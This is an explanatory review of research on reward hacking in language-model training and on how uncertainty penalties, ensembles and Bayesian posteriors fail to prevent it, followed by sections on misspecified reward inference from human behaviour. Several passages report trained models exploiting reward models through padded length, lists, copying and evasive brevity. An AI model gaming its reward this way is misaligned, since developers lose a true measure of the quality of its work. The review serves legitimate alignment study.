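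Reward models trained on comparisons have no common reference point for their scores. If one model scores every answer to a prompt 10 points lower than the others do, a worst-case rule will always use that model's score. Before combining the scores, Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the training that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

The five reward models in each ensemble had either different pretraining seeds or the same pretraining seed and different fine-tuning seeds. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the selected answer above an ordinary answer from the starting model. All the ensembles in the table use the 3-billion-parameter models.

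| How the answer was chosen | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Same pretraining, mean score | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Different pretraining, mean score | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Different pretraining, mean minus one standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Different pretraining, lowest score | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The two rules that penalise disagreement did slightly worse than the plain mean. They did better only for summaries and smaller reward models, and by a point or less at the smallest size. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging, which corrects for the optimizer's curse without risk aversion. A developer who already has an ensemble has reason to doubt that an extra penalty will add much.

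Ensembles made a larger difference under reinforcement learning. With the smallest reward models and a fairly strong drift penalty, an assistant trained on one reward model scored almost the same with the evaluator as one trained on an ensemble, 1.43 versus 1.51. When the team cut the penalty to a quarter of that strength, the single-model assistant's score fell to −0.35. Assistants trained on ensembles scored 0.04 when the reward models shared pretraining and 1.22 when their pretraining differed. Even the ensemble with different pretraining did worse than at an intermediate penalty, where its assistant scored 1.75.

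These scores may be too generous, since the evaluator learned from the same human judgements as the models it was checking. The team also had PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those judgements, compare the answers. It also preferred the ensembles' answers to those of single models, but its comparisons revealed more reward hacking than the first evaluator's scores.

### The hacks that survived

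Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the trained models wrote. They found five habits that the ensemble had not prevented:

- **Lists.** About 8 per cent of the assistant replies in the human data were lists. After training, the share was about half.
- **Length.** Reddit summaries doubled in length, although people had only slightly preferred longer ones.
- **Copying.** The longest passage that a summary shared with the original post also doubled.
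- **Brevity.** Models trained to be faithful to a news article wrote ever shorter summaries.
- **Missing figures.** The same models left out numbers, which are easy to get wrong.

The last two habits explain why ensembles hardly helped on the news task. A summary that states very little contains few errors, and every reward model scored such summaries highly.

The reward models did not always agree fully. The share of lists rose to about half under three of the five individual models and under the ensemble's mean. A rule that gave more weight to the other two models might have produced fewer lists, but the only ensemble curves published are for the mean. For the other habits, the individual models' curves moved in the same direction, so there would have been little disagreement to penalize.

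Eisenstein and colleagues explain this by arguing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation pushes answers away from the boundary, into regions where all the members may extrapolate in the same way. For example, the human data contained a slight preference for longer summaries, but nothing in it showed when a summary was too long. They suggest looking for methods that explicitly account for distance from the training data.

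### An approximate posterior

A Bayesian reward model is one attempt to prevent this exploitation. Yang and colleagues start from an ordinary reward model that they trained with LoRA, a method that freezes the pretrained weights and learns small matrices to add to them. They then place a bell curve over the learned weights, centred on their trained values. The curve is narrower for weights where moving away from the trained value quickly worsens the fit to the human choices in the training data.

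This gives every answer a variance as well as a score:

variance = gᵀ Σ g

Here g lists how strongly the answer's score depends on each weight, and Σ is the covariance of the bell curve. An answer's variance is high if its score depends on weights that the training pairs left uncertain. The researchers subtract a multiple of the variance, or of its square root, from the score.

They tested the method with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters and a proxy of 70 million. For each of 1,000 prompts, a language model wrote 12,500 answers. As N grew, the ordinary proxy eventually selected answers with lower true reward. The penalty reduced this over-optimisation, and its two versions performed about equally well. The test covered only best-of-N, so it doesn't show whether the penalty would have stopped the loop about integrity and quality, which came from reinforcement learning.

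The method takes much less compute than training several models, but its posterior covers only the added matrices. It treats the pretrained weights as certain, although most of the useful variety in the Google experiments came from pretraining. The posterior is also centred on one trained solution, so it gives almost no probability to a very different reward model that fits the same judgements equally well.

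### Less risk for the same average

Yang's penalty changes which answer wins. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, use uncertainty during training instead, to decide how far the language model may move. They extend the earlier theory by two of them, in which a policy changes less where reward estimates are noisy. The model maximises

reward − variance × log(new probability / old probability)

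Making an answer more likely is therefore cheap if the reward models agree about it and expensive if they don't.

The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, against ten reward models, 80 times with the variance term and 80 times without it. They used a larger reward model to measure true reward. Average true reward was statistically the same, at 0.34 and 0.31. The results varied much less with the variance term, and the share of runs that ended up worse than the original GPT-2 fell from 29 to 5 per cent. This lower risk is a substantial gain for a developer who will train and release only one model.

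The risk also fell in six further tests, from 36 to 7 per cent in one but only from 48 to 41 per cent in another. These tests are weaker evidence about reward hacking because the training reward had no systematic error for the trained model to exploit. A language model gave each answer a range of scores, the midpoint counted as the truth, and the training reward was a random point in the range, so the errors averaged out to zero.

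### Penalising unusual answers

The most striking recent results come from a penalty that needs only one reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) adapts a technique that makes game-playing agents explore. The technique gives an agent extra reward for situations it predicts badly, because those are likely to be new. Yu and colleagues instead subtract reward for answers on which a predictor has a large error.

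They take the reward model's internal representation of an answer, a long list of numbers from one of its middle layers, and train a smaller network to predict it. The training answers come from the language model itself and need no human labels. The network predicts well for answers like these and badly for others, so its squared error serves as the penalty:

cautious score = reward − λ × ‖predicted representation − actual representation‖²

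The language model was Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. The predictor was trained only on answers to training questions from GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems. The researchers then tested best-of-N on new GSM8K questions, the harder mathematics problems in MATH-500, and the non-mathematical BIG-Bench Hard. The table gives the share of correct answers at N = 512, with the highest share at any N in brackets.

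| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% (79.3%) | 81.1% (82.6%) | 80.3% (81.3%) |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% (11.5%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% (17.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed nearly all of the decline that stronger selection causes. On BIG-Bench Hard, the reward model alone picked a correct answer from 512 candidates less than 2 per cent of the time. Adding the penalty raised this to 11 per cent.

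The right-hand column shows results for a rule that ignores the reward estimate and picks the answer the predictor scores as most typical. This rule beat the combined score on both unfamiliar tests, and on BIG-Bench Hard it was twice as accurate. Preferring typical answers helped more on these tests than the reward model did, so a developer would have done best to ignore the reward model. Carey's plain imitators beat quantilizers in two out of three games for much the same reason.

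The penalty also measures distance from familiar answers rather than uncertainty about the reward. It contains no alternative reward functions and no probabilities. A correct answer in an unusual style therefore gets a large penalty, while a mistake that the language model makes often gets a small one because nobody removed wrong answers from the predictor's training data.

Part of the gain on GSM8K probably comes from formatting. The instructions asked for the final number after a particular marker. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the marker first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. For another question, a short, correct answer with the marker rose from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues observe that on easier problems most answers contain the right number, so the penalty helps at least by filtering out badly formatted ones. A simple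 check for the marker might produce some of the same gain.

How well the penalty works depends on the representation it uses, the size of the predictor and the penalty's weight. When a randomly initialised network replaced the reward model's representation, accuracy at N = 512 did not exceed 75 per cent at any penalty weight tested. Larger predictors fitted familiar answers better but detected unusual ones less well, because they could also predict representations absent from their training data. In the GSM8K comparison, accuracy was 81.0 per cent with a penalty weight of 0.8 and 72.5 per cent with a weight of 0.2. The paper's appendix lists 0.2 as the setting used, which is hard to reconcile with the headline figure.

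The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, cautious selection approaches the best available answer as N grows. The proof treats answers as points in space. It assumes that the reward model is exactly right along a small set of familiar directions and errs only along the others, which don't affect the true reward. In this setting ordinary best-of-N also keeps improving with N, but more slowly, so the theorem doesn't explain the decline seen in the experiments.

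### When distance amounts to uncertainty

Under stronger assumptions, distance from familiar answers does limit how wrong a reward model can be. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives the argument for rewards that are weighted sums of an answer's features h. Let Δ be the error in the weights, and let Σ describe how the features vary among answers from the starting model. Then

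|error on an answer| = |Δᵀh| ≤ √(Δᵀ Σ Δ) × √(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h)

The reward model's error on an answer is at most the product of two factors. The first is the typical size of its error on ordinary answers. The second is the answer's distance from ordinary answers, where a deviation counts for more if ordinary answers seldom vary in that direction. If the typical error is 0.1, the reward model could misjudge an answer at distance 20 by up to 2 points. Subtracting those 2 points from the predicted reward gives a lower bound on the true reward.

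The bound covers errors that an ensemble's members share, because it doesn't depend on their disagreement. It holds only if the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, so it again assumes that the hypothesis class is adequate. It is also a worst-case bound, so many answers at distance 20 will lose 2 points even though their scores are accurate.

### Pessimism about the whole distribution

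Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume nothing about features, only that the reward model's average squared error is small on ordinary answers from the base model. This allows large errors on rare answers. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the average squared error is 0.0001, the reward model may be completely wrong about one answer in 10,000. If best-of-N draws 100 candidates, there is a 1 per cent chance that they include such an answer. With 10,000 candidates the chance is 63 per cent, and if the answer has the top score, best-of-N will select it.

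Their method changes the probability of each answer instead of its score:

new probability = base probability × max(0, (score − cutoff) / β)

The method sets the cutoff so that the probabilities add up to one, and β controls the degree of caution. Suppose nearly all answers score either 0.4 or 0.6, in equal numbers, and one in 10,000 is worthless but scores 1. With β = 0.1, the cutoff is about 0.4. The method then almost always returns an answer that scores 0.6, and returns the worthless one 6 times in 10,000. Drawing more candidates doesn't change these rates. A quantilizer also limits how much more likely any answer can become, but it treats all answers above its cutoff alike.

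Huang and colleagues prove that the average shortfall from a good policy is at most on the order of √(C × ε²), where ε² is the average squared error and C measures how rare the good policy's answers are under the base model. If that policy picks evenly from the best 1 per cent of answers, C is 100, and with the error given above, the shortfall is around 0.1. No method that only samples answers and scores them can guarantee much better. Best-of-N can't match this guarantee in general, even with the best choice of N.

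The practical gains were smaller. Huang and colleagues compared the method with best-of-N, with N set to 8,192, on mathematics and science questions using Phi-3-Mini, another small language model. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N left GSM8K accuracy 5.6 per cent below the base model's, while the pessimistic method finished 0.9 per cent above it. With the two largest reward models, best-of-N did slightly better, with gains over the base model of 12.1 per cent against 12.0 and 13.1 per cent against 12.4. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that the gains were small because best-of-N is close to optimal on tasks where answers are simply right or wrong.

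The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method because the researchers chose the best β for each case and kept N fixed. The ideal β depends on C and ε², which a developer usually doesn't know. Yu and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the comparison, consider the method too conservative in practice. It penalises all unusual answers equally, including those that the reward model judges correctly.

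### A claim that conservatism backfires

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, argue that caution can make reward hacking worse. They trained three versions of a language model on preference judgements from another AI model, each with a different strength of pull towards the original model. They then trained each version further against three reward models. Their measure of hacking damage rose from 31 to 43 to 146 as the pull got stronger.

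The result has little bearing on uncertainty penalties. The varied parameter controls how closely a model must stick to its starting point, regardless of whether its reward is uncertain. The later training maximised the mean of the three reward models' scores without penalising disagreement between them.

The evidence for the paradox is also weak. Three settings would fall in the predicted order one time in six by chance. The parameter also changed the second stage of training, so its effect on the first is hard to isolate. The damage measure sums over only the moments when the proxy had risen more than true accuracy, but for most of the run true accuracy had risen more. The proposed cause is that a stronger pull makes the model's answers less varied, but they were almost equally varied at all three settings, and the derivation in the paper's appendix implies the reverse effect.

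### Reward models in released systems

The computing power needed for training is one obstacle to using ensembles in products. Yu and colleagues write that a good reward model takes about as much computing power to train as the language model it is based on, so organisations typically train just one for each domain. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists lighter variants, such as one shared network with several final layers, or several LoRA adapters on one base model. Their members share the pretrained weights, which saves computing power but also makes the members more alike.

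Another variant averages the weights of several reward models to produce a single one. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemma 3, a family of open models, lists weight-averaged reward models among the models' training signals. This method is related to ensembles, but it is not an uncertainty penalty. The averaged model gives only one score per answer, so there is no disagreement to penalize.

Developers have also reduced their reliance on such models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards rewards that a program can verify, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, because these withstand much longer optimisation. Much of what people want from a language model cannot be checked this way. In the paper's two areas of study, clinical counselling and creative writing, training on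 a preference reward model kept raising the score that model gave, while results on outside benchmarks eventually declined.

Their remedy penalises specific bad habits instead of estimating uncertainty. At intervals during training, a language model reads a sample of the answers, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to score highly, and writes a penalty for each. A second model applies the penalties to every answer. The penalties allowed longer training and improved the benchmark results. Without them, the habits spread to most answers and even to the trained model's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The penalties still helped after the researchers had retrained the reward model on the habits they had found.

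## How can a posterior become certain of a wrong reward?

Eisenstein and colleagues trained ensembles whose members made the same mistake, so the ensembles did not prevent overlong summaries. An exact Bayesian posterior can fail in the same way, because its probabilities add up to one even if every hypothesis is wrong.

### Where the probability goes

Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, writes that statistical models almost never describe exactly how the data arose. What Bayes' rule does then depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that earlier sections used for how far a language model had drifted. If P is the true distribution of observations and Q is what a hypothesis predicts, then

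KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The sum runs over every possible observation x. The divergence is zero if the hypothesis's predictions are exactly right. Otherwise, it is how much lower the hypothesis's log-probability for each observation is, on average, than a perfect predictor's.

Each observation x multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by Q₁(x)/Q₂(x). The logarithm of the odds therefore grows by an average of

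Σ P(x) ln(Q₁(x) / Q₂(x)) = KL(P ‖ Q₂) − KL(P ‖ Q₁)

Probability moves steadily towards the hypothesis with the smaller divergence. Only the difference between the divergences matters, so a bad hypothesis gains probability as easily as a good one if the alternative is worse by the same margin.

Suppose a person chooses route A over route B 60 per cent of the time. One hypothesis predicts 70 per cent and the other 45 per cent. In the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the first hypothesis puts A's reward 0.85 points above B's, and the second puts it 0.20 points below. The true gap is 0.41 points in A's favour. The KL divergences from the true choice probabilities to the two predictions are 0.0226 and 0.0452, so the log odds in favour of the 70 per cent hypothesis grow on average by the difference, about 0.0226 per choice. If the two hypotheses start out equally probable, the expected log odds correspond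 to about 93 to 1 after 200 choices and about 83,000 to 1 after 500.

By then the data also show that the winning hypothesis is wrong. It predicts about 350 choices of A in 500, give or take 10, and the person has made about 300. A statistician testing the hypothesis by itself would reject it, but Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other.

Chance also matters more than these averages suggest. In about one run in six, the 45 per cent hypothesis is ahead after 500 choices. The posterior is usually concentrated on whichever hypothesis leads, and in about 86 per cent of runs it gives one of the two wrong hypotheses a probability of at least 0.95.

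The closest hypothesis may rank the routes in the wrong order. If the first hypothesis predicted 80 per cent instead of 70, its divergence would be 0.105, and after 200 choices the odds would favour the 45 per cent hypothesis by about 145,000 to 1. The robot would then be sure that the person prefers B.

Closeness in this sense also differs from closeness in percentage points. Jewson points out that the penalty for an observation grows without limit as the probability assigned to it approaches zero, so rare observations can decide the outcome. Suppose a person chooses A 97 per cent of the time and B otherwise. A hypothesis that predicts A 99.99 per cent of the time has a divergence of 0.142, while one that predicts 80 per cent has a divergence of 0.130. With enough data, the posterior will favour the second hypothesis, although it is off by 17 points and the first by only 3, because the first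 gives B a probability of just 0.01 per cent.

### What the theorems guarantee

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) gives the general result, which is that the posterior ends up confined to a set of hypotheses called the asymptotic carrier. If this set has several members, the posterior may keep shifting among them. Suppose a person chooses A exactly half the time, and one hypothesis predicts 60 per cent while the other predicts 40 per cent. The two are equally far from the truth, so each choice moves the log odds up or down by 0.41 at random. After 10,000 choices there is about a 91 per cent chance that the posterior is more than 99 per cent sure of one of them, and with more data it will at some point become just as sure of the other.

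Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the theory to very large hypothesis classes. They proved that the posterior settles near the closest hypothesis if the prior gives enough probability to hypotheses around it and the class is not too complex. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples showing that the condition on the prior is not enough on its own.

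A wrong assumption is sometimes harmless. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian who wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still learn the right curve through the data, because the closest hypothesis has that curve and is wrong only about the noise.

Even then, the posterior's width can be misleading. With a correct model and plenty of data, a range with 95 per cent of the posterior probability will contain the true value in about 95 per cent of repeated experiments. In *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, Kleijn and van der Vaart show that this need not hold when the model is wrong. Jewson notes that a larger sample reduces the influence of a poor prior but generally not the effect of a wrong model.

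### An action that every hypothesis gets wrong

The robot can also take a third route, C, which the person has never had the chance to take. Under both hypotheses, its reward is +5, but its true reward is −100. The posterior mean and the worst case across the hypotheses are both 5. The standard deviation is zero, so an uncertainty penalty subtracts nothing. Every cautious rule described earlier therefore gives C a score of 5, far above those of A and B, and the robot takes it.

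The robot also has no reason to ask first, because C is the best plan under both hypotheses. The hypotheses agreed about C before the robot observed any choices, so the 500 observed choices did not cause this error. They did not correct it because none of them involved C.

Concentration causes a different problem when the hypotheses disagree about C. Suppose the 45 per cent hypothesis had valued C correctly, at −100. With equal probabilities, the average value of C is −47.5 and even an ordinary planner refuses it. At odds of 83,000 to 1, the average is just below 5 and the planner accepts. A strict worst-case planner would still refuse, because the 45 per cent hypothesis keeps a tiny probability. But practical planners sample from the posterior, and a 1-of-20 planner would include that hypothesis in only about one of every 4,000 samples of 20. The robot has effectively discarded the only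 hypothesis that was right about C, because that hypothesis was worse at predicting the choice between A and B.

### Three sources of false certainty

A robot can become certain of a wrong reward because none of the reward functions it considers describes what people want, because its model of how people's behaviour depends on their reward is wrong, or because it calculates the posterior inaccurately. One system can have all three faults, and each needs a different remedy.

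The robot that values terrain by a weighted sum of red, green and blue has the first fault. If lava's colour is exactly halfway between dirt's and the target's, any weighted sum gives lava a value halfway between theirs. Once the robot has learned that dirt is worth 0.1 and the target is worth 1, every candidate reward that fits these values puts lava at 0.55. A planner therefore finds no disagreement about lava, and more evidence about dirt and the target only makes the robot surer of 0.55.

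The colours don't have to line up so neatly. If the reward has only three weights, knowing the values of three different terrains nearly fixes them, so every candidate that fits gives a new terrain almost the same value. With 50 weights, as in Lavaland, the robot was rightly unsure about lava. The same evidence can therefore make a robot more confident with a small hypothesis class than with a large one.

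The second fault lies in the assumed link between reward and behaviour. In the earlier example, a robot watched Alice choose a detour five times and raised its probability that grass is bad from 0.5 to 0.94. It treated her choices as five separate decisions. If she decided once and then repeated the route from habit, the robot has only one choice as evidence, and the probability should be 0.64. The robot has then counted the same evidence five times, even though the correct reward is among its candidates.

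The third fault can occur even when the hypothesis class is correct. To save computation, engineers often use variational Bayes, which approximates the exact posterior with the closest match from a family of simpler distributions. These distributions commonly treat the weights as independent. Suppose the data determine the sum of two weights well but their difference poorly, and in the exact posterior each weight has a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is −0.95. If both distributions are normal, the best independent approximation gives each weight a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.95²), or 0.31. For a route whose score depends on the difference between the weights, the standard deviation falls from 1.97 to 0.44, and an uncertainty penalty based on it would be less than a quarter of the right size.

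More computation can fix this third fault but not the other two. In *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, Wang and Blei prove that the variational posterior centres on the value with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. The exact posterior settles on the same value under the usual conditions. An engineer may therefore find that the two posteriors agree closely even though both are centred on the same wrong reward.

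### Which wrong assumptions about people are harmless?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, so it depends on the assumed link between them. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in that link leave the result intact. In their framework, the learner assumes that a reward R produces behaviour f(R), but people really behave according to a different rule g. With unlimited data the learner finds a reward R_h that satisfies

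f(R_h) = g(R*)

where R* is the true reward. In other words, R_h explains the observed behaviour perfectly under the wrong assumption. The theorems concern how much R_h and R* can differ.

They apply two standards. The weaker one requires the learned reward to have the same best policies as the true reward. The stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if the best policy is unavailable at deployment. The table shows how wrong each common assumption can be with the learned reward still meeting these standards.

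| Assumed behaviour | Best policies still right | Whole ranking still right |
|---|---|---|
| People always act optimally | for no error at all | for no error at all |
| Boltzmann rationality | if people sometimes take every action but take the best ones most often | only if the error is in β |
| Maximum causal entropy | no simple condition known | only if the error is in the weight on randomness |

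Maximum causal entropy assumes that people maximise their reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random. The Boltzmann model is the most tolerant of the three. An error in β is harmless because doubling β has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If people are more careful in some situations than in others, the Boltzmann model still identifies their best policies but may get the rest of the ranking wrong. If they regularly prefer a worse action, as someone with a bad habit does, it may get even the best policies wrong.

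None of the three models is robust to an error in the discount rate (how much less a reward counts for each step of delay) or in the assumed effects of actions. In 2023 Skalse and Abate expected a small error of this kind to cause only a small error in the reward, but their next paper showed that this is not guaranteed.

### How large can the error become?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards from 0, if they rank all policies identically, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so a learned reward that far from the true one may be no better than an arbitrary one. They prove that if there is any error in the assumed discount rate or the assumed effects of actions, no bound below 0.5 on the distance between the learned and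 true rewards holds for every possible true reward.

Their explanation for the discount rate uses a person who can go straight to a destination or stop on the way. One possible reward gives nothing for either part of the detour, while another gives 950 points for reaching the stop and takes away 1,000 for leaving it. For a person with a discount rate of 0.95, the detour is worth 950 − 0.95 × 1,000 = 0 under the second reward too, so both rewards lead to the same behaviour. At a discount rate of 0.96, the second reward makes the detour worth −10, and multiplying both amounts by a thousand makes it −10,000. We therefore cannot tell from the person's behaviour which reward is right, but with a slight mismatch in discounting, scaling up the amounts can make the detour's value differ between the two rewards by any amount.

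The example for the effects of actions is a slippery grid. When a person tries to step right, they are equally likely to move right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Consider two rewards that fit what such a person does:

| Movement | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | +1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | +1 | +2 |
| Straight left | −1 | +1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |

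Moving straight up or down earns nothing under either reward. On the slippery grid, trying to step right earns 1 point on average under both rewards, since (−1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1, and trying to step left loses 1 point on average, so a person with either reward will keep trying to go right. On a dry grid, where every step goes in the intended direction, going right earns more under the first reward and going left earns more under the second.

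If the learner correctly models the grid as slippery, it can keep both rewards in its posterior, and a cautious planner can then account for their disagreement on dry ground. But if the learner wrongly models the grid as dry, it infers that the person likes moving straight right and rejects the second reward, because someone with that reward would have gone left. The posterior is then certain of the first reward, so the planner has no disagreement to account for.

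Even when the learner's assumptions are right, the standard models cannot guarantee a good reward for a deployment environment where actions have different effects than in training, as Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Rewards that fit the same training behaviour can be as far apart as the scale allows in the new environment. A system that keeps only one of these rewards cannot account for the possibility that it is the wrong one.

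Another theorem covers small errors in the observed behaviour, such as those from watching a person only a limited number of times. In any model where behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the Boltzmann model, an arbitrarily small error can reverse the inferred ranking. With β = 1, a person chooses A over B 50.25 per cent of the time if they value A 0.01 points more than B, and 49.75 per cent of the time if they value it 0.01 points less, so an error of half a percentage point is enough to confuse the two preferences.

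Skalse and Abate agree that this case is not very worrying by itself, since people rarely care so little. But excluding small rewards does not remove the problem, because a reward can contain large numbers and still give different policies nearly the same total if most of what it gives is taken back a step later, as with the 950 and 1,000 points above.

### How much the worst cases matter

These are worst-case results, and a single pair of awkward rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. They do not show that a learner with a slightly wrong discount rate will usually make a large error. Whether an engineer should worry about the theorems depends on how likely people are to have rewards like those in the examples. Someone whose reward gives 950 points at one step and removes 1,000 at the next would be unusual, and a sensible prior would give that reward little probability. Experiments are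 needed to find out how large the error is for ordinary people and tasks.

Skalse and Abate discuss restricting the learner to a smaller set of rewards that leaves out the awkward pairs. This could restore a guarantee, but only if the true reward is still in the set. If an engineer restricts the set so much that it excludes the true reward, the attempt to fix the second fault introduces the first.

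Another response is to have the system learn both what people want and how that affects their behaviour. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that limits this approach. Even if a learner is designed to favour the simplest combination of reward and behaviour rule, some degenerate combinations will always explain the data as well as the right one. For example, a person who keeps walking into a door may be clumsy or may enjoy it. The system therefore needs some assumptions about people that don't come from the data, and these may be wrong.

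### When the posterior misses the best hypothesis it has

So far, the posterior has favoured the closest hypothesis whenever there was a single closest one. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) show in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* that even this can fail for a very long time in an ordinary statistical problem. They generated data in which an output depended on four inputs plus random noise. The Bayesian learner chose among models with up to 50 inputs, all of which assumed the same amount of noise at every data point. When the noise was in fact the same at every point, the learner soon found the right four inputs, and adding models with up to 100 inputs made no difference.

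The researchers then made half the data points easy, setting all the inputs and the output to zero, with no noise. They increased the noise in the other half to keep the overall amount the same. The four-input model still contained the correct relationship and was still the closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. But as data accumulated, the posterior moved to models with more and more inputs, whose predictions were much worse. The learner was also overconfident, because its errors were larger than it predicted.

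The posterior eventually recovered with up to 50 inputs, and took far more data to recover with up to 100. Grünwald and van Ommen take this as a strong sign that it would never recover with an unlimited number of inputs. They did not prove this for their problem, but an earlier paper by Grünwald and John Langford proved such a failure for a more artificial problem.

The easy points caused the trouble even though they lay exactly on the correct line. In a related version of the experiment with about 100 data points, a learner that saw only the noisy half did very well. A single model has to assume the same noise everywhere. But all the models predict roughly zero when the inputs are zero, and the predictions of complicated models differ elsewhere, so a mixture of them is precise at the easy points and vague at the others. The mixture therefore matches the true pattern of noise better than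 the best single model can. Bayes' rule favors the mixture because it predicts probabilities well, even though its average prediction, which is what the user wants, is worse.

Grünwald and van Ommen describe their data as "evilly chosen" and say further study is needed to tell whether similar failures occur in real data. Giving the data less weight than Bayes' rule prescribes largely solved the problem in their tests. Their experiments concerned regression, but reward learners commonly make a similar assumption by using a single β for all of a person's choices. Someone may compare two routes carefully in the morning and carelessly when tired, even with the same amount at stake. The regression result gives a reason to doubt that the posterior will then concentrate on the correct reward, even if that reward is among the candidates.

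## What happens when a reward learner misunderstands people?

Worst-case theorems don't show how often ordinary behaviour misleads a learner. *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) collects everyday cases where it could. Someone walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes they knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk, not a drink. Someone else keeps forgetting their password, and the learner infers that they like resetting it. A third person takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. They may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

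A simulation of procrastination shows how confident a learner can become in such a mistake. A person has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work subtracts 1 point, whichever day they do it, and the reward for finishing shrinks very slightly with each day's delay. A rational person who thinks the task worth doing would do it on the first day, but this person waits until the last. After six days, a learner that assumed rational behaviour with some random error was very confident that the person valued the task at less than 1 point. When the person finally did the work, the learner attributed all of their behaviour to randomness and returned to roughly its starting estimate. By then, an assistant acting on the earlier estimate might have removed the task from their calendar.

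A second learner also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give the present extra weight, and never became confident that the person didn't care. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the effort of working is worth −1 point, finishing is worth 3, and the person counts everything after today at half its value. Working today is worth −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 to them, and working tomorrow is worth half of (−1 + 3), or 1. They therefore prefer to put the work off each day until the last, when they do it. So someone who values finishing three times as much as they dislike the work can behave just as this person did.

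Long-term plans can also mislead a reward learner. If someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100, a model in which they enjoy boring work predicts their behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time. A model that has the right goal but is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it may predict behaviour less well, and would then lose probability to the first. This matters when a shortcut to the goal appears, because the first model predicts that the person will ignore it. Steinhardt and Evans consider it reasonable to object that a detailed record of the person's behaviour would show signs of the goal, but they point out that language models built on grammatical structure had predicted text less well than those that treated it as a simple sequence of words. The records may also lack the necessary detail. For example, a website can log someone reading course notes most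 evenings without ever recording the exam they are studying for.

Even a model that predicted people's behaviour perfectly could be wrong about what they value. Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed. A model that assumed he values smoking would predict his behaviour perfectly, but an assistant that offered him cigarettes on that assumption would not be helping him.

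People's irrationality harms reward learning less than the learner's ignorance of it does. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners that knew how a simulated person was irrational with learners that assumed Boltzmann rationality. When the learner knew, the person's mistakes sometimes even made their preferences easier to infer. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality impaired learning far more than any of the irrationalities did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because a better one is too far ahead for them to notice. The learner assumes that they saw both and infers that the nearby one is nearly as good.

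### Options the person never had

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies robots that are wrong about which options a person had, like the robot unaware of Alice's fence. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping is all they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet learns that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

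Freedman and colleagues use a letter and a number to classify errors in a robot's list of the options a person had. The letter is A if the best option was open to the person and B if it existed only in the robot's assumptions. The number is 1 if the list omits some of the person's options, 2 if it adds options the person did not have, and 3 if it does both. To compare the classes, they simulated people demonstrating routes in four 20 × 20 gridworlds with lava, with 24 trials for each class. They measured regret, the true reward the robot lost by planning with the wrong list instead of the right one.

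| Class | Best option open to the person? | Robot's list | Robot's confidence | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | yes | omits options | usually too high | 0.04 |
| A2 | yes | adds options | usually too low | −0.04 |
| A3 | yes | does both | usually too high | −0.001 |
| B2 | no | adds options | usually too low | 0.23 |
| B3 | no | does both | no clear pattern | 2.06 |

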